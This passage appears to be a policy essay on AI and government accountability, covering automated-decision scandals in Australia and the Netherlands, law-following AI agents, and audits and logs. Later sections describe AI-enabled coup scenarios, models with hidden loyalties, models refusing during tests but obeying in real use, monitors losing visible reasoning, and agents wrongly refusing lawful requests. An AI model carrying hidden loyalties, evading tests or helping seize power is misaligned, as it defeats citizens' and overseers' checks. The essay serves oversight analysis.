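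The Royal Commission also recommended a law on automated decisions, with a body to monitor them. In its response, the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It held a public consultation, and in July 2026 it gave the attorney-general the task of developing a framework.

More than three years after the report, Parliament had still not passed the law. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member, introduced her own version (Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026)). The bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally forbid them to automate discretionary judgements. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), which tracks the bill, shows no progress since then. Bills from independents rarely pass without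 government support.

Meanwhile, the government has automated more decisions about vulnerable people. Since November 2025 it has required the use of a tool that sets how much support an older person receives, based on answers a human assessor collects. iTnews reported that assessors could not override the result and that people had requested 834 internal reviews. The Senate passed a bill to let assessors override the tool, but by July the lower house had not.

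A government bill on disability support went further and let computers make decisions that involve discretion or judgement. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that it had few safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review. *Robodebt encore* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that the bill passed in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the automation clause survived unchanged. If it did, the government has learned to get legal authority before automating decisions, which it failed to do for Robodebt. That authority would not make the decisions accurate, and it would remove the argument that won Amato's case.

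### Whether the Netherlands changed

The Dutch government opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, two years after Amsterdam and Helsinki started theirs. Each entry describes what an algorithm does, what data it uses and how people supervise it. The register addresses the secrecy in the SyRI case, but agencies did not have to take part. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in central government, only 5 per cent of which were in the register. Agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems in use. The AI Act's mandatory register will not cover benefit systems until December 2027.

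Auditors found problems that the register could not reveal. In 2022 the Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms in detail, and six failed its basic requirements. Some agencies could not show that they had checked for bias, and others had poor control over who could change the software. The auditors could inspect systems without waiting for a victim to sue, but they could not order an agency to switch one off.

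From 2012, DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used an algorithm to choose students for checks on whether they lived away from their parents. It gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education, younger students and those who lived close to their parents. These criteria did not include ethnicity, but they disproportionately selected students with a migration background. DUO kept using the algorithm for more than three years after the SyRI ruling and stopped only in June 2023, when journalists exposed the pattern.

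The government responded faster this time. It apologised in March 2024, and that November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students. It refunded the fines and returned the grants it had reclaimed without making each student prove discrimination, which avoided much of the delay that childcare victims had faced.

The Dutch parliament has also passed a broader data-sharing law, dubbed "Super SyRI" by critics, which took effect in March 2025. It lets public bodies and some private ones pool information about organised crime and fraud, but forbids them to use algorithms whose results nobody can trace and check. The reasoning of the 2020 ruling therefore now binds agencies that were not part of the case.

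Amsterdam took a more careful approach. The city developed a model to select welfare applications for investigation, tested it for bias and consulted a council of benefit recipients, who opposed it. Its developers reduced the model's bias against people with a migration background, but in a 2023 trial it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often instead. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city abandoned the model after the trial, before putting it into regular use.

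## When AI does the work of officials who could refuse

The public learned about the NSA's phone records programme because a contractor leaked a court order, and about Mobile Fortify because someone leaked ICE's emails. Government lawyers failed to stop Robodebt in Australia and the childcare scandal in the Netherlands, but inquiries later learned from their warnings what the ministries had known. All of these people knew about the conduct because the government needed staff to carry it out. AI agents, which plan and complete tasks on a computer with little supervision, could take over much of that work. An agent built to obey every instruction would not object to an illegal order or tell anyone about it.

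### How refusal limits a government

In March 2004 James Comey, the acting US attorney general, refused to certify that President Bush's secret surveillance programme was lawful. Bush renewed it without his certification. But Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and others prepared to resign, and Bush suspended the collection of internet records that they considered illegal. The collection resumed within months with a court's approval.

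Refusal mattered more in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Legislators voted to end martial law within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said legislators were able to vote so quickly partly because soldiers and police were slow to carry out their orders. Commanders testified that Yoon had told them to drag legislators out of the chamber, which he denied.

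Whether anyone refuses to carry out an illegal plan or leaks it depends on how many officials it needs, as well as on their courage. If a plan needs 100 officials, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or leaking, the chance that at least one will is over 99 per cent. If AI agents do most of the work and the plan needs only five officials, that chance falls to about 23 per cent. These figures only illustrate the effect, because real officials influence each other and a leader can choose loyal ones.

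Human refusal is an unreliable check. Officials kept Australia's Robodebt scheme running while it issued false debts to hundreds of thousands of people. Officials can also obstruct lawful policies that voters chose, and an AI agent that carried out those policies would serve democracy better than a civil servant who quietly delayed them. Replacing officials with AI agents harms democracy when the agents would also carry out illegal orders.

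### AI and seizures of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make the most far-reaching version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. Anyone who wants to seize a state, or stay in office illegally, has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI systems could do those people's jobs, a small group might no longer need their cooperation.

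They describe three ways this could become possible. A government might deploy AI systems that obey its leader personally instead of the law. Someone involved in building the systems might give them a hidden loyalty that remains when other institutions adopt the systems. Or a few people might have sole use of AI far more capable than anyone else's. Their remedies include training models to refuse to help with a seizure of power, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to the most capable systems.

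The argument assumes that AI will become good enough to replace most of the people a government relies on, including some who use force. It also assumes that the systems will reliably obey whoever controls them, and that institutions will hand over the work before they build safeguards. All three assumptions can be disputed. Soldiers and police do physical work that software cannot do alone. Opponents of a coup would have AI too, unless access was very unequal. Coup plotters might also hesitate to rely on systems that developers still struggle to control.

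These objections make a sudden takeover less likely, but they apply less to a smaller threat. A government could use AI agents to choose which opponents to investigate or deport without replacing any soldiers. It would have to replace only some of the analysts and caseworkers who now see such decisions, and software already does part of their work.

### Designing agents to refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be built to refuse illegal orders. They should also refuse to use illegal methods to carry out legal orders. The paper calls agents without these limits "AI henchmen".

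Under the proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without making them persons with rights. It would also require developers and government bodies to design the agents to meet those duties, which would include core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Older proposals of this kind relied on programmers to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because current models can read statutes and court decisions, and an agent could consult a human lawyer about hard cases.

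The case for law-following AI is stronger in government than in business. Immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, their employers may pay any damages, and a president can pardon federal crimes. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, add that an AI agent does not fear prison, disgrace or a hostile committee hearing. More than forty scholars attended the workshop. They disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain companies that use agents, but few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human staff.

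Basing refusals on law also answers part of the objection to Anthropic's contractual limits, because a legislature would have made the rules. But unless a statute requires a model to refuse illegal orders, the Pentagon could still exclude a supplier for training it to do so. The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion partly because a model might refuse an instruction in the middle of an operation.

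### Who would decide what the law is

If the executive's own lawyers decide what an AI agent may do, the agent will refuse very little that the executive wants. In August 2002 the Justice Department advised the CIA that it could waterboard a prisoner without breaking the law against torture. The department later withdrew the opinion, but until then an agent that treated it as binding would have complied. In February 2025 Trump ordered all executive branch employees to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. If the same rule applied to AI agents, a president could override an agent's refusal by issuing a legal opinion.

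An agent could instead predict what a court would decide, an approach the workshop considered. This works best where courts rule often, such as on welfare appeals. It works badly for secret surveillance and combat, because few of those cases reach a judgment. The answer also depends on which court's ruling the agent predicts. The secret FISA court approved the bulk collection of phone records that a federal appeals court later found unlawful.

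Someone also has to choose how an AI agent interprets statutes. A textualist agent would follow the ordinary meaning of the words, while a purposivist one would read them in light of what the legislature was trying to achieve. Judges disagree about which method to use in individual cases, but a developer's choice would apply to every decision its agents made.

A more modest version would avoid some of these problems. A legislature could list acts that no government agent may perform, such as falsifying evidence or disobeying a court order, and let a body outside the executive settle disputes about the list. US military law offers a precedent for a high threshold. It presumes that orders are lawful, except for patently illegal ones such as an order to commit a crime. A short list would miss many abuses, but the president's lawyers would find it harder to explain away.

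### An order to audit charities

Suppose that after a summer of protests, a senior official at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, tells an AI agent to audit every charity that paid for "disruptive demonstrations". The agent finds 600 charities that paid for buses, placards or legal help. The normal selection rules would have picked about 12 of them for audit.

Part of the order may be lawful, because a charity that organises illegal acts can lose its tax exemption. But the First Amendment protects peaceful marches, and officials may not use audits to punish opinions. A 1998 law makes it a crime for the president, White House staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer. It is unclear whether that law applies here, because the official has not told the agent where the idea came from, and a group of 600 charities may not count as a "particular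 taxpayer".

A textualist agent might therefore start the audits, while a purposivist one might refuse because Congress wanted to keep politics out of tax enforcement. A good human examiner would probably audit the 12, refuse to audit the others just because they funded protests, and ask for the official's reasons in writing. If the request seemed to come from the White House, the examiner would also have to report it to an inspector general, as the 1998 law requires of any IRS officer or employee who receives a forbidden request. An AI agent is neither an officer nor an employee, so Congress would need to extend that duty to the agents or to the people who run them.

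The official could also reword the order, telling the agent to audit charities whose transport costs doubled in a year. Such a rise could be a reasonable sign of misused money, and the new order might still cover 450 of the 600 charities. If the official gave it in a new session, the agent might have no record of the first order and no reason to suspect anything.

The second order shows the main weakness of law-following AI, which is that it does not stop abuse that is legal or looks legal. Whether an act is legal often depends on why someone did it, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent do not apply straightforwardly to AI. It also warns that some acts that are harmless when people do them become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, each step in identifying a city's protesters from purchased location data may be legal,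 so a law-following agent could do all of it unless Congress changed the law.

### Testing whether an agent would refuse

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before entrusting them with power. A basic test would give an agent hundreds of legal and illegal orders, then count how many illegal ones it carried out and how many legal ones it refused.

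Wrongful refusals matter too. If agents handled 100,000 lawful requests a day and wrongly refused 1 per cent, they would hold up 1,000 requests a day, including some from people waiting for benefits. Many laws also work tolerably only because nobody enforces them fully. Workshop participants discussed whether agents that complied with every rule would enforce some provisions more strictly than legislators intended. An agent might also learn to refuse some groups more often, for example by treating men's requests with more suspicion because men commit more violent crime.

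Models' knowledge of the law has improved quickly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 model earned several A+ grades in 2025, according to the workshop proceedings. But an exam does not measure whether a model will refuse an order from its user. According to the proceedings, test questions can also leak into training data, courts' published opinions often leave out part of their reasoning, and results from one country may not apply in another.

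*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an assessment of the proposal, questions whether developers can ensure that models keep complying with the law. A model might refuse during a test but obey in real use, or a later update might weaken its refusals. A government that controls its own copy of a model could also retrain it to stop refusing. An outside body would therefore have to test the version in use and repeat the tests after each significant change.

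### AI as a tool for courts and legislatures

AI could also strengthen the institutions that oversee government. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a trade-off more than a century old. Governments need experts to deal with complex problems, but judges, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the experts have done. Courts have responded by checking procedure, so agencies produce enormous records to protect themselves. The US Environmental Protection Agency's recent revision of one air pollution limit took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation.

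AI could make such records much less work to read. A congressional aide could ask which assumptions produced a cost estimate and how the result would change under different ones. Someone denied a disability benefit could get a specific explanation instead of a form letter. Correcting software can also affect more cases than correcting one official, because an order to fix a fault applies to every case the system handles.

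Caputo proposes three legal changes to support this:

- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system they use to make rules or decide cases. It would record the system's purpose, data, test results, known faults and changes, and people could use it in court.
- An update that significantly changed the system's decisions would require public notice, much as a change to the underlying rule does.
- Courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had audited the system properly. Challengers could still win by showing a specific flaw.

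A file like this could have exposed Robodebt's income averaging early, because the method applied to everyone. It would help much less with secret programmes, whose records the public and most judges never see. AI also cannot make legislators use what they learn. Caputo accepts that Congress may prefer not to oversee an agency, and that agencies could design their explanatory tools to favour their own policies. The approach also depends on audits becoming cheaper relative to the systems they cover; otherwise, the files will just add paperwork.

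### How a later government could exploit good procedures

In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) uses a mathematical model to explore a less obvious danger in the clear review criteria an agency needs to use AI lawfully. Criteria for which actions pass and which need a closer look make illegal conduct easier to spot, but they also let people inside the government learn what will pass. A later government inherits that knowledge along with the system.

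The model has three stages. First, a country sets its safeguards. Second, its institutions, under pressure to save money, decide how much work to route through AI and how far to standardise the review. Third, a new government takes over, and there is some chance that it wants to escape democratic control. If it does, it can break the law openly or look for actions that pass review but still weaken the courts, the opposition or other checks.

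The second method is trial and error. Officials submit an action and, if it fails review, revise it and try again. Suppose each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful action that passes review and stays in force long enough to matter. With 20 attempts at each of ten decision points, the chance that at least one such action gets through is about 18 per cent. With 100 decision points, it is about 86 per cent. Cutting the attempts at each of those 100 points from 20 to two would reduce the chance to about 18 per cent.

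In a traditional agency, many people would see these attempts, and some might refuse to take part or leak what they saw. AI removes much of that resistance, so an approach that works once is easier to repeat.

The model's most surprising result concerns standardisation. The probability F that such a government succeeds is:

F = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^−(μ₀ + ηxs)

Here F₀ is the chance that open lawbreaking succeeds, x is the amount of work that passes through AI, and s is the degree of standardisation. The term μ₀ covers abuse that would be possible without the standardised system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit it. More standardisation lowers F₀ because clear records expose open lawbreaking, but it also raises ηxs because the criteria become easier to learn.

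The first effect weakens as standardisation (s) increases, so the second can overtake it. With one set of assumed values, F falls from 40 per cent without standardisation to about 22 per cent when s is 0.7, then rises to 26 per cent when s is 1. Peterson also finds that a temporary push to save money can leave a lasting risk, because later governments may find it too expensive to dismantle the system completely.

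These results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how often they hold in real agencies. The reversal can disappear if clearer rules remove legal grey areas quickly enough. The charity audits show how the mechanism could work. In the model, good records for outsiders reduce the risk, while unlimited test runs for insiders increase it. To reduce the risk, agencies can limit how many versions an official may submit, keep reviewers separate from the people who carry out the policy, and make harmful decisions quick to reverse.

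Under Caputo's proposal that courts defer to audited systems, an agency that could repeat an audit until its system passed would gain legal protection without becoming more trustworthy. The record should therefore include failed audits and rejected versions, and the agency should not choose its own auditor.

### Notifying legislatures about autonomous operations

Some operations are too secret for a public record. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) propose that governments notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising any offensive cyber weapon that can act without a person approving each attack and could affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable harm, and confirm that officials had assessed whether the attack was proportionate. The committee could question the reviewers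 in private and publish a redacted finding.

The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, such as a raid to capture a particular person, but it reports offensive cyber operations in a briefing every three months. Requiring notice of individual cyber operations within 72 hours would therefore extend an existing practice.

A bigger obstacle to the proposal is that the laws giving committees access to secrets often exclude particular operations. Malik and colleagues compared six committees and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today.

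| Committee | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | They receive notice of covert action, but military cyber operations go to the defence committees |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | It generally cannot examine an operation until the prime minister agrees that it is over |
| Australian intelligence committee | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or planned |
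| French intelligence delegation | The law withholds current operations and the government's instructions about them |
| German oversight panel | It oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units |
| Indian defence committee | It has no legal right to classified briefings |

Canada's law offers a possible compromise. A minister can block a review of an ongoing operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the start. Legislators would then know that the operation existed, even if they could not examine it yet.

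The proposal is useful but narrow. It would not cover surveillance, immigration enforcement or target lists that an officer approves. An autonomous attack could finish long before the committee received notice, and the committee would have no power to stop it. A government could also avoid the duty to notify if that duty depended on an internal finding that the system qualified, so Malik and colleagues want authorisation itself to trigger the notice.

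The proposal also relies on human witnesses. The committee would detect a superficial review by questioning the people who carried it out, since a false story is hard to keep up through several rounds of questions. If an AI agent had reviewed the attack and an officer had only signed the result, the officer might honestly know very little.

### What governments have adopted

Governments have mainly adopted rules that make AI easier to review. Peterson lists Canada's directive on automated decisions, Britain's standard for recording algorithms, the Dutch algorithm register and the EU's AI Act. None of these requires an AI agent to refuse an illegal order. Law-following AI still appears to be a research and policy proposal, although O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. The 72-hour notice would need new legislation in all six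 countries, and Caputo's legal changes are also still proposals.

### What logs and audits can show

An agency's logs can record who gave an agent an instruction, which version of the model received it, what data the agent opened and what it did. In the charity example, they would include both orders and the 600 names. An inspector general could infer a great deal from the change in wording without knowing anything about how the model works internally. The logs must be stored where the official cannot delete them, and someone outside the agency must have the right to read them.

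Logs are much less reliable as evidence of why a model did something. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can search it for signs of misconduct. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves monitors less to search. The explanations models do write can also mislead. Caputo warns that a system denying someone a benefit might give reasons that did not determine the outcome, or cite evidence that is not in the file.

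Auditors can still test what a system does. They could give the tax agent 500 pairs of charity files, with the two files in each pair identical except that one charity supports the government and the other opposes it. If the agent selected 40 of the supporters and 90 of the opponents, the auditors would have strong evidence of bias even if the agent had recorded no reasons.

This method works less well for hidden loyalties and for refusals that happen only during tests, because the auditors would have to guess which situation changes the model's behaviour. Until they have a better way to find out, a government can keep people involved in the decisions where refusal matters most, such as opening a politically sensitive investigation or ordering an arrest. Those people need enough time and information to understand what they are approving, and legal protection if they say no.
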